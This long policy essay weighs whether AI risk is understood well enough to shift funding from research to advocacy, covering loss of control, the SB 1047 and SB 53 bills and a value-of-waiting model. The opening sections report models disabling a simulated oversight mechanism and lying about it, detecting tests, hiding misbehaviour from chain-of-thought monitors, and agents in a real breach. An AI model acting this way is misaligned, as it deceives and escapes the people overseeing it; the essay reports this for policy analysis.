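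Models have also behaved in more worrying ways in laboratories. When researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it used to be. Bengio and colleagues concluded from evidence up to late 2025 that AI systems were not yet capable enough to cause a severe loss of control, partly because they failed at long tasks.

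The breach of Hugging Face a few months later changed the evidence. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said that it combined ability, a misaligned goal and opportunity in a real system rather than a laboratory. The people responsible did stop the agents. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat uncertainty about it as a sign of safety. Bengio also chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, so the panel's assessment and the report's are less independent than they might appear.

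It is still very hard to estimate a probability from such incidents. Some experts think human extinction is plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In 2026, Britain's Alan Turing Institute reported broad agreement that catastrophic AI risk is a "realistic possibility", according to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*. People who think the chance is 1% and people who think it is 50% could both agree with that.

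Remedies are the weakest part of the case. Developers can limit what an AI system can access, monitor what it does and read its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before they answer. But training a model not to misbehave sometimes teaches it to hide the misbehaviour from the monitor. According to Rudaw, the UN panel's preliminary report in July found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. The Turing Institute likewise regards the AI "kill switch" as a metaphor that engineers have not yet turned into a proven device.

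People understand loss of control well enough to take it seriously, and probably well enough to require incident reports and limits on what agents may access. But they can't name a set of rules that would make very capable systems safe.

### Are known measures going unused?

Segerie would accept much of this, and he agrees that nobody robustly knows how to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. But he complains that companies and governments aren't even using the measures they already have. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, he quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. Five years ago Shlegeris thought that preventing AI systems from acting against their developers would take profound new insights. He now thinks researchers know of roughly 40 measures, none especially hard, that would probably remove much of the problem. He has also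 become much more pessimistic about how many of these measures companies will have the time or desire to take.

The remark is worth taking seriously because Shlegeris works on the problem. But it is an informal guess, and the quotation leaves out what the 40 things are and how many anyone has tested.

Segerie also cites ratings of AI companies' risk management by SaferAI, a non-profit. Anthropic scored highest, at 35%. A company that adopted every good practice found at any of its competitors would score 59%. The 24-point gap is good evidence for Segerie, because each of those practices is already in use somewhere. The other 41 points are harder to interpret, because some may represent simple measures that every company neglects and others may require methods that nobody has worked out. A high score also doesn't prove that a company's models are safe.

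Reading a model's chain of thought helps developers catch misbehaviour only if they haven't trained the model to make its reasoning look good. Anthropic has admitted that it accidentally trained models this way more than once. Better research would not have helped much, because the company already knew to avoid the mistake.

Segerie's favourite example is DNA synthesis screening. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous pathogen. Buying synthetic DNA is probably the easiest way to make a modified pathogen, so the check covers an important step whether or not the customer used AI. Biosecurity experts have recommended screening for years, and the US government's AI Action Plan mentions it, but Segerie complained in July 2026 that it still wasn't compulsory.

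That example is now out of date, because the United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* story listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Biosecurity experts gave the rules "tempered praise". The long delay still supports Segerie's point that a sensible measure can take years to be adopted. Even good screening would leave gaps. RAND's researchers argue that no single safeguard can stop people from using AI to develop weapons, as Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports, and recommend combining screening with limits on access, detection of misuse, deterrence and preparation for an attack.

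The claim that known measures go unused is convincing on the whole, but those measures may not be enough. Most of them target current systems, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI doubts that today's safeguards will keep working once AI agents can understand and plan around them. Segerie replies that a harder problem calls for more political will, because governments would have to slow development to give researchers time. That is a reasonable answer, but it means that the value of advocacy depends partly on the research it would allow.

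### What would political will achieve?

Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, has tried to estimate how much difference political will would make. According to Segerie's essay, he compares several scenarios. In "Plan D", roughly the present situation, perhaps ten people inside each leading company are trying to put safety measures in place. In "Plan A", governments enforce a strong international agreement and slow AI development. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, a relative reduction of 84%.

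Greenblatt has since raised the Plan A figure to about 19%, which lowers the estimated reduction in risk to 58%. Segerie explains that the original figure would require a nearly ideal version of the plan. Even on the revised estimate, political will would reduce the risk more than almost anything else people have proposed. But the chance of takeover would still be almost one in five after the world had done most of what advocates want. Greenblatt's numbers compare a world with a strong agreement to one without. They don't estimate how likely any campaign is to bring that agreement about, so they don't measure what a bigger advocacy budget would achieve. A detailed scenario he helped write depends on the United States and China reaching a deal by 2029.

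These are one person's judgements. Segerie trusts them partly because Greenblatt has a good record of forecasting AI capabilities, but predicting what models will be able to do is a different skill from predicting whether they will seize power. Nobody can check forecasts about seizing power against a series of past cases.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think such numbers are too unreliable to guide policy, as they argued in 2024 and again in *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. Car insurers can estimate risk from millions of past accidents, and poker players can calculate it from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI takeover have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, so their estimates are only personal judgements. The *International AI Safety Report*, to which both men later contributed but which need not reflect their views, describes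 the likelihood of loss of control as uncertain and doesn't put a number on it.

Their objection barely weakens the case for cheap measures. A government doesn't need to choose between risk estimates of 5% and 45% before it requires companies to report serious incidents. The objection matters much more for costly or irreversible measures. Dean Ball fears locking in bad rules, but Segerie replies that doing nothing is far more dangerous if the chance of takeover is about even. He identifies Ball's lower estimate as their main disagreement. If neither estimate has a sound basis, calling the risk "understood" can't settle their argument.

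### What remains open

The main unknown about AI's role in cyberattacks is its scale. Researchers still can't say how much of the rise in attacks is due to AI, or whether wider access to capable models would help defenders more than attackers. Better incident data would help answer both questions, but companies may not provide it unless a law requires them to, so advocating for such a law could make the research easier.

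In biology, the most useful next step would be a larger laboratory trial with current models and more realistic users. Bengio and colleagues note that experts still disagree about whether AI mainly makes trained people more efficient or gives novices abilities they would otherwise lack. The answer affects policy because refusing suspicious questions from the public does little to stop a state laboratory that has its own biologists and an open-weight model. Many of the safeguards for specialised biological tools also still lack thorough testing. Biologists would have to do most of this work, so these gaps are a weak reason to hire more governance researchers.

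The most serious gaps in understanding concern loss of control. Researchers don't know whether the misbehaviour they see now will get worse as models improve, whether people could reliably shut down a widely deployed system, or what evidence would prove that they could. Engineers will have to answer most of these questions. Governance researchers also need to work out how capable a system must be before the law should require stronger safeguards, and which systems should never have access to power grids, banks or the computers that run other AI models. Bengio and colleagues found no reliable way to set the capability threshold, but a campaign for binding limits would have to propose one.

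## Can further study delay action?

Segerie regards further study of a well-understood risk as a form of avoidance. That is a reason to fund less of it only if the study delays something that would otherwise happen. This could happen in three ways. Companies that oppose a rule can call for more research to delay it. Officials can require such strong evidence of a risk to justify a rule that nobody can provide it without information the rule would have made companies disclose. And funders and researchers can keep choosing study because it is familiar and rarely gets anyone into trouble.

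Only the third is a direct argument for moving philanthropic money from research to advocacy. A company can call for more research whether or not charities fund any, and an official who demands impossible proof will still demand it if charities fund less research.

### Calls for research as a tactic

Tobacco is the clearest case of deliberate delay. Studies in the early 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1954 the American Cancer Society found that smokers had a 52% higher death rate. That year the manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty while privately funding research that confirmed the harm, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recount in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study for the state's governor. The manufacturers also backed research organisations that would call for more studies. The US Surgeon General formally linked cigarettes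 to lung cancer in 1964, and the first regulation, a one-line warning on the packet, came in 1966. The companies had lobbied for the single line and fought a South Dakota bill that would have added a skull and crossbones.

The tobacco companies' internal papers, which later became public, show that this was a tactic. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". There is similar evidence about oil companies. A 1968 report for their trade association linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later forecast warming fairly accurately while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative.

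In both industries, the companies delayed action by exploiting whatever uncertainty the research had left. The research itself did not cause the delay, and the public learned about the harm from independent studies.

There is much less evidence that AI companies are doing the same. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects recent statements that resemble the old ones. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued against new rules until people understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told California's governor that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. The paper also asks readers to guess which of three unattributed quotations came from the AI debate and which from defenders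 of tobacco and fossil fuels, which is quite hard.

But a sincere sceptic and a cynical lobbyist would ask for more study in the same words. Casper and colleagues offer no internal documents showing that an AI developer privately accepts a risk while publicly asking for more study. Some AI executives even advertise the dangers of their products. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) mentions the cynical explanation that these executives want regulators to rely on them for advice, but that would be a different tactic from the tobacco industry's.

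In 2024, the newsletter Transformer proposed asking anyone who wants rules to wait for evidence what evidence would be enough. They could support an "if-then commitment", which requires a company to have specific safeguards in place once a model shows a certain ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Someone who asks for more evidence but won't name any such trigger probably doesn't want the rule at all.

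### Evidence that only a rule would produce

Casper and colleagues make a stronger argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They think insisting on evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to get, because AI companies hold much of it and choose what to release.

The main example is Bing Chat, an assistant that Microsoft launched in February 2023. It sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the decisions that had led to it. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid putting such problems in writing. One guide for businesses warns that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help the other side in a lawsuit. Without a duty to document dangers, even a careful company may know too little about its own products, and outsiders will know even less.

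Casper and colleagues describe several other biases in the evidence. Researchers study what they can measure, so they catch a model's openly prejudiced statements more easily than its subtler associations. They have little data on disasters that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth, and those successes encouraged engineers to discount warnings. AI researchers also come disproportionately from a few countries and from groups that have benefited from technology. A study of 100 influential machine learning papers found that they overwhelmingly emphasised performance over users' rights or ethics. Finally, the industry pays for much of the research. Hiscott cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had worked for big technology companies or taken their money.

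Most of these biases would lead people to underestimate harm, and Casper and colleagues pay less attention to pressures to overestimate it. Much of the research on catastrophic risk depends on funders who already take that risk very seriously, so researchers who want another grant have some reason to find danger. Biased evidence is a good reason to look for better evidence, but no one can work out how large the risk is from the bias alone.

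Casper and colleagues resolve this by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules would improve understanding.

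They list 15 policies that would do this. Governments would set up institutes to study risks and test models. Developers would have to register their most advanced models, even unreleased ones, and document nine things in all if registration counts as one:

| Before release | In operation |
|---|---|
| Registration with the government | Reports on use and effects after release |
| Intended uses and basic facts about the model | Security measures |
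| The developer's own risk assessment | Computing power used |
| An independent risk assessment | Shutdown procedures |
| Plans to reduce the risks | |

The other five policies would give the public redacted copies of the documents and the authorities full copies, let courts compare a defendant's documents with its competitors', require labels on AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers, and require prompt reports of serious incidents. By the paper's count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 policies and partly adopted five as of February 2025. The United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute. No country the paper covered let courts compare companies' documents in this way.

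Casper and colleagues answer the objections that the burden would be too heavy and that disclosure would lead to stricter rules. They say the burden would be light because leading developers have already promised to do many of these things. They also say disclosure would lead to stricter rules only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

The second answer is better than the first. The claim that the cost of registering a few extra models is practically negligible seems fair, but a yearly independent risk assessment would take much more work than registration. A company that expects a court to compare its safety plan with its rivals' may also change what it builds, so some of the "process" rules would have substantive effects.

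Still, the basic argument holds despite these complaints. In reply to the evidence objection, the Center for AI Policy argued that even if today's safety tests were worthless, it would only be unreasonable to require particular safety results. Lawmakers could still require companies to report how much they spend on security or what went wrong in an incident.

### The case for a high standard

The best-known case for caution is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which Bommasani, Arora and colleagues published on 24 September 2024, during the argument over California's bill SB 1047. They argue that "highly committal" policies should meet a high evidentiary standard, because significant laws that misunderstand a risk may do more harm than good.

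American and European rules applied to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but Bommasani and colleagues could find no solid evidence for the thresholds. If lawmakers choose the wrong threshold, they may burden harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond existing tools, since there is little point in restricting a model that tells people only what a search engine would. Hong and colleagues later made this comparison in their laboratory trial.

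Their most useful idea was a blueprint that would match possible findings to policy responses in advance. People who disagree about whether AI will soon make large cyberattacks easier could still agree on what to do if it does. The blueprint resembles the if-then commitments that *Transformer* recommended.

Casper and colleagues thought the paper's four milestones, which began with a classification of risks, were so vague that existing work arguably met them already. They also complained that five of the 17 authors had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. That complaint is fair, but the ties are poor evidence of a wish to delay. One of the five, Fei-Fei Li, later co-led the California study, which recommended more disclosure and warned that the opportunity to regulate might pass.

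By July 2025 the two groups' positions were much closer. Bommasani, Li and 18 other scholars acknowledged in a new *Science* paper that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to prevent regulation. They now recommended requiring large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, legally protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith, and monitoring harm after release. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani said the key idea was for policy to speed up the production of evidence, so that a lack of it doesn't keep governments from acting.

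Both groups therefore want disclosure, and a campaign for it can cite either. They disagree about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Casper and colleagues give little weight to the absence of proven harm because they distrust the existing evidence. Bommasani and colleagues put more trust in expert panels that weigh the evidence and look for consensus. They also want disclosure duties to be proportionate to the burden, and they warn against relying too heavily on computing power to decide whom the rules cover. Casper and colleagues accept computing-power thresholds for process rules because the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork.

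The disagreement matters most for loss of control. A government can run a trial to study the marginal risk of a chatbot that gives biology advice, but it can't run a trial of an AI's irreversible escape, so strictly requiring observed harm would rule out acting in time. The 2025 California study instead counts simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence. It points out that people can predict the great harm a nuclear weapon would cause without watching one explode. However, physicists have a tested theory of nuclear explosions, and nobody has an equally good theory of how advanced AI will behave.

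### Do funders prefer study because it is comfortable?

Green-Lowe complains that AI safety funders favour research because they are mostly researchers themselves. To support this, he looked through the public biographies of staff at five large grantmakers. He found one person who definitely had expertise in political advocacy, five who might, and ten with a little experience. He counted each uncertain case as half an expert and each of the ten as 15% of one, for a total of five experts. He counted 19 researchers in a similar way.

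He argues that there are no good reasons to fund so much research, and concludes from this that grantmakers must be influenced by their backgrounds and friendships, though he admits he can't read their minds. His suspicion has some support, because Open Philanthropy warned in 2016 that its way of choosing grants could produce an insulated group of people who reinforced one another's views.

But he hasn't ruled out other explanations. American tax law, the Center for AI Policy's own management problems and Muehlhauser's doubts about which policies would help could all have led to the same grants. The staffing figures fit both theories, because a grantmaker with sound reasons to fund research would also hire researchers to judge the applications.

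Caleb Watney's appointment at Coefficient Giving may soon provide a better test. If professional background explains the old pattern, the funder's grants should shift noticeably towards advocacy even if the applications don't improve. For now, the claim that study is a comfortable habit is plausible but rests mainly on Green-Lowe's interpretation.

### What happened in other fields

Even an honest research programme can help people who want to delay action, as happened with acid rain. In 1980 the US Congress set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program, which spent ten years and more than $500 million studying the problem. The Reagan administration argued through most of that decade that the government needed to know more before it made power stations cut their sulphur emissions, and having a large official study under way made that position easier to defend.

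Yet Congress didn't wait for the final results. In November 1990, President George H. W. Bush signed a law to cut the emissions, and the programme published its final integrated assessment the following year. Politics explains the timing better than science does. During his 1988 campaign, Bush had promised to act. In 1989 George Mitchell of Maine, a state that suffered from acid rain, replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader.

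No one can say how much earlier a law would have passed without the programme, since Reagan and Byrd would have resisted one anyway. The research was also useful, because it found less damage to forests than many people had feared, and its emissions records helped officials put the law into practice. But the law's greatest benefit turned out to be cleaner air to breathe, which had not been the main subject of the ten-year study.

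Governments acted to protect the ozone layer while research was still under way. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs, gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had detected the damage. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Researchers had not yet firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. They did so soon afterwards, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase the gases out completely.

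The treaty made this easier by requiring governments to review the rules against new scientific evidence at least every four years, so they could start with a partial measure and tighten it as they learned more. Governments acted even though, according to Casper and colleagues, industry tried to cast doubt on the ozone science, so that tactic doesn't always work. It also helped that a few companies made most of the CFCs and could develop substitutes. AI developers have no obvious substitute for more capable models.

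These examples all come from people looking back at warnings that proved right. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, has the same problem. It covers more than 30 cases, including asbestos and leaded petrol, in which governments mostly acted long after the first credible warnings. Its editors chose cases for their lessons about late action, so the collection can't show how often early warnings turn out to be right.

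The second volume partly addresses this with a review of 88 supposed false alarms. The reviewers accepted only four as false alarms, including the 1976 American swine flu scare and the fear that the sweetener saccharin caused cancer in people. In most of the others, the risk was real, scientists were still arguing about it, or governments had never regulated it.

The reviewers started from examples that critics of regulation had put forward, so four in 88 is not a general false-alarm rate. Warnings that everyone quickly forgot would appear in neither collection. The review suggests that the critics' favourite examples are weaker than they claim, but a governor can't use it to judge how much to trust a new warning about AI.

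### California's year of study

The best-documented AI case is SB 1047, a bill passed by California's legislature in 2024. It would have regulated models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than a set amount of computing power. According to AGORA's archived copy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), developers would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut a model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

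Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but refused to accept a solution that lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He also thought smaller models might prove just as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered, and objected that the bill ignored whether people were using a model in a risky setting.

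CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom and said AI regulation was "in its infancy". Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, complained in a California State Senate press release that the governor had called the risks urgent while insisting on caution. He also denied that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

Newsom announced the study along with the veto, as Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li and two other academic leaders oversaw it. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, that June. The report took no position on any bill, but it recommended transparency, independent assessment of models, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and warned against waiting too long. It cited the early internet, whose designers had neglected security. In 1988 a student's program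 infected 5–10% of all connected machines in a day, and by the time the internet became commercial, the flaws were very hard to remove.

The study also reported that evidence of danger had grown since the veto. It cited safeguards that Anthropic had added to a new model in May 2025 and Google's report that one of its models had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. These findings came from the companies' voluntary reports and would have appeared without the governor's study. They weaken the claim that officials can't get evidence unless a law compels disclosure, though a company can stop publishing such reports whenever they become inconvenient.

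Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. Amendments of 5 September contained its main disclosure duties, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The analysis also names three advocacy groups as sponsors, so the expert study wasn't the only influence on the bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. The law made California the first state with a law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), calls SB 1047 the stricter version. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows how much stricter SB 1047 was.

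| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some modified versions | Over 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No general ban, but large developers must follow their own published safety framework |
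| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Information about each model | Compliance statement to the Attorney General | Public report at release; large developers must summarise their risk assessments |
| Use inside the company | Safeguards before any use beyond training and testing | Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of any risk assessments |
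| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None, though large developers must disclose how far outsiders took part in assessments |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Main penalty | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation that causes harm or imminent danger, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |

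Compulsory disclosure began about a year later because of the delay. California laws normally take effect the January after they pass, so developers would have started preparing safety plans and reporting incidents under SB 1047 in 2025, rather than under SB 53 in 2026. Several leading companies were already publishing safety plans and test results, which reduced the effect of the delay, but the least open companies could disclose as little as they liked for another year.

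The state also gave up the audits, the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases and most of the potential financial penalties. Any newly trained model covered by SB 1047 would have cost at least $100 million, so the maximum penalty for a first harmful violation would have been at least $10 million, ten times the new limit. The definition of an incident also narrowed. SB 1047 included cases where a model did something nobody had asked for, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, if an AI agent breaks into another company's computers and injures nobody, the developer may have to report it only if the agent deceived the developer to evade its controls and this materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The difference could matter for breaches like the one at Hugging Face in 2026.

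The study is not to blame for all of this. It recommended independent assessment, and lawmakers still left out the compulsory audit. Newsom's demand for evidence was reasonable for the ban on releases, which would have required companies and courts to judge a risk that experts couldn't estimate, but it was a poor reason to postpone incident reports. SB 1047 contained both measures, however, and a California governor can't approve only part of an ordinary bill. A separate disclosure bill in 2024 might have avoided the year's delay, if Newsom had been willing to sign it.

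In return, the state got a law its governor would accept and some better disclosure rules. The public now receives a report on each new advanced model, and large developers must give the state their assessments of risks from models they use internally. SB 53's opening findings borrow some of the study's wording, which suggests the study helped justify the law even if it produced little new evidence.

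A year later, Newsom's complaint about regulating models by size still applied, since SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047. The threshold is also harder to update, because SB 1047 would have required a state agency to revise it every year, whereas under SB 53 officials can only recommend changes to the legislature.

Enforcement is another weakness. Without audits, the state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). Starting in January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish summaries of reported incidents. Outsiders will then have their first chance to see whether the law is producing evidence that companies would otherwise have kept private.

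## When is it worth waiting for more evidence?

Governor Newsom's veto gave California an extra year to study AI before it passed a law. Economists judge whether a delay like this is worthwhile by comparing what a government might learn by waiting with what it might lose.

The value of information is how much better people can expect a decision to turn out if they gather evidence first. Evidence is valuable only if it could change the decision, so someone who always carries an umbrella gains nothing by checking whether rain is forecast.

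Waiting is most attractive when an action is hard to undo. Arrow and Fisher made this point about conservation in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates it with a forest that an owner could preserve or clear for farming. The owner knows what crops would earn but not what the forest will prove to be worth. Preserving it permanently brings 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later brings 140. An owner who waits to find out can therefore get 140 instead of 60 if the forest doesn't prove valuable. The expected gain from keeping the choice open is the option value of delay.

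Although this seems to favour postponing any law that would be hard to repeal, irreversibility alone can't settle whether to wait. The OECD points out that climate policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. A government that waits avoids spending money it could never recover, but the planet keeps warming in the meantime, and some of the damage is permanent. AI policy has the same problem. Companies can't recover what they spend obeying a pointless rule, and lawmakers may never repeal it. But nobody can reverse human extinction, or recall a dangerous model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

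### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an AI risk has a 0.3 probability of being real and would do 100 units of harm if it is. A rule would cut that harm to 40 units. The rule costs 10 units in total, including 2 in the first year. After that year, the government will learn for certain whether the risk is real.

Whether to wait also depends on q, the chance that after a year's wait it is too late to reduce a real risk, and L, the chance that an attempt to repeal an unnecessary rule fails.

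| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0.3 × 100 | 30 |
| Adopt the rule for good | 10 + 0.3 × 40 | 22 |
| Wait a year, then adopt the rule if the risk is real | 0.3 × [50 × (1 − q) + 100 × q] | 15 + 15q |
| Adopt the rule now and try to repeal it if the risk is unreal | 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × (2 + 8L) | 16.4 + 5.6L |

A government that waits loses nothing if the risk is not real. If the risk is real and there is still time to act, it loses 50, made up of 10 for the rule and 40 in harm. If it is too late, it loses 100 in harm. A government that acts now also loses 50 if the risk is real. If the risk is not real, it loses 2 in the first year, and another 8 if it can't get rid of the rule.

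If waiting never makes it too late to act, perfect evidence reduces the expected cost from 22 to 15, so the government shouldn't pay more than 7 for the research. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that option value also cannot exceed the value of information. Any chance of being too late reduces the value of waiting. If that chance, q, is 0.2, waiting saves only 4 compared with a permanent rule.

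But a government can also learn while a rule is in force, so the fairer comparison is between the last two rows. Acting now is better when q is above 0.09 if repeal always works, above 0.28 if it works half the time, and above 0.47 if it never works.

A year's study would rarely settle the question. Suppose instead that it gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the risk is real. Waiting then costs 19.4 + 12q, because the government will sometimes ignore a real risk or regulate one that isn't real. Acting now, then repealing the regulation if the study finds that the risk isn't real, costs 20.64 + 1.36L.

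| Chance that repeal fails (L) | Acting now wins with perfect evidence if q exceeds | Acting now wins with 80% accurate evidence if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.22 |

Imperfect evidence makes waiting much less attractive when repeal is difficult. It makes almost no difference when repeal is easy, because a government that acts first relies on the same study to decide whether to repeal the rule, and may repeal one it needed. A study that was right only two-thirds of the time would not change the decision. The rule is worth having whenever the chance that the risk is real exceeds one in six, and even a reassuring result would leave the chance slightly above that.

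Sometimes adopting a rule improves the evidence, as Casper and his colleagues argue is true of disclosure rules. Suppose the evidence would be perfect with the rule and 80% accurate without it. Acting now would then be better than waiting, even if there were no danger of acting too late, as long as repeal failed no more than about half the time.

The results also depend heavily on the rule's cost relative to the harm. A rule that cost 16, with the same share in the first year, would still be better than never acting. But if nobody could ever repeal it, waiting for perfect evidence would be better unless q exceeded 0.85. If the rule cost 10 and all the harms were ten times as large, that threshold would be 0.04.

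### Lock-in and short timelines

Dean Ball's worry about lock-in is mainly a claim that L is high. Ball, who was the main staff writer on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told 80,000 Hours that "regulation invites path dependency". He would accept small regulatory steps now but not ambitious ones, because he thinks nobody yet knows enough about what they would be regulating.

One of Ball's examples is continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills after training. Developers might achieve it by letting a model take in far more text at once, which would need few changes to the rules. Or they might let the model alter itself as it works, which Ball thinks would create a different set of risks. A law that assumed one method could be badly suited to the other.

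He also worries that a rule could make AI more dangerous. He thinks openly available models may stop a few companies from becoming too powerful, though he admits such models might turn out to be terrible. If these models do spread power, a law that suppressed them would do more damage than the wasted 8 units in the example, so lock-in would be worse than the formula implies.

Ball has given several reasons to expect bad rules to last. According to the Alexander Hamilton Institute, where he is a board member, he fears that public employees and professions threatened by AI will distort rules about models over time. In January 2025 he described American chip export controls, particularly a new "diffusion rule", as a case study in how "rules beget more rules".

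But the Trump administration abandoned the diffusion rule four months later, before companies had to comply with it. Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. A president can undo an order or an agency's rule fairly easily, while repealing a federal statute takes a majority in both houses of Congress and usually the president's agreement. So L varies widely with the kind of rule, and Ball's argument is strongest against detailed statutes.

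People who expect very capable AI soon are making a claim about q. If superintelligence could arrive within a few years, each year of waiting may use up much of the time left to prepare. Passing and enforcing a law takes time too. Green-Lowe estimated in May 2025 that even a federal bill with massive support might not take effect until October 2027. Since that support didn't exist, he thought 2030 was more realistic. He also warned that AI companies could become too powerful to regulate, especially once the armed forces depended on their products. A government that spends a year gathering evidence before it starts writing a law would therefore go without that law's protection for much more than a year.

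Timelines don't fully explain the disagreement, though, because Ball also expects general superintelligence, probably within five to ten years. Unlike many advocates, he thinks a model is unlikely to turn against humanity. In the example, this would lower the 0.3 as well as q. Some libertarians would go further and never adopt special rules for AI. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* cites Adam Thierer's case for "permissionless innovation", in which governments would enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards.

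Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball for 80,000 Hours, made the case for acting early. Officials need time to set up a system, and starting early lets them correct its faults before it matters. He argued that waiting for AI to settle down is hopeless because it will keep changing. Ball replied that democratic governments should mostly react to events, but he makes an exception for well-defined problems. For instance, engineers already know that powerful quantum computers would break today's encryption, so it makes sense to replace that encryption now. He thinks parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity are similar.

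Ball changed his position as evidence arrived. He opposed SB 1047, partly because he was unsure exactly what the catastrophic risks were. Within about a month of the bill's final amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasoned at length before answering. He concluded from it that AI would improve quickly, and he later supported the lighter SB 53. He thinks California lost little by waiting because there was no catastrophe that SB 1047 would have prevented. But a year without a catastrophe is poor evidence that the risk was small.

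Segerie gives lock-in less attention. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, he replies that AI policy already suffers from a flawed regulatory regime. This is true but doesn't answer Ball, since a new law could make that regime worse and harder to fix.

### Rules that expire or start later

Legislators can lower L by writing a sunset clause into the law, so that it ends on a fixed date unless lawmakers vote to renew it. Supporters then need a majority to keep the law, instead of opponents needing one to repeal it.

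Setting an expiry date doesn't always work. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. By then, people had built their work around the powers, and voting to let them lapse looked risky.

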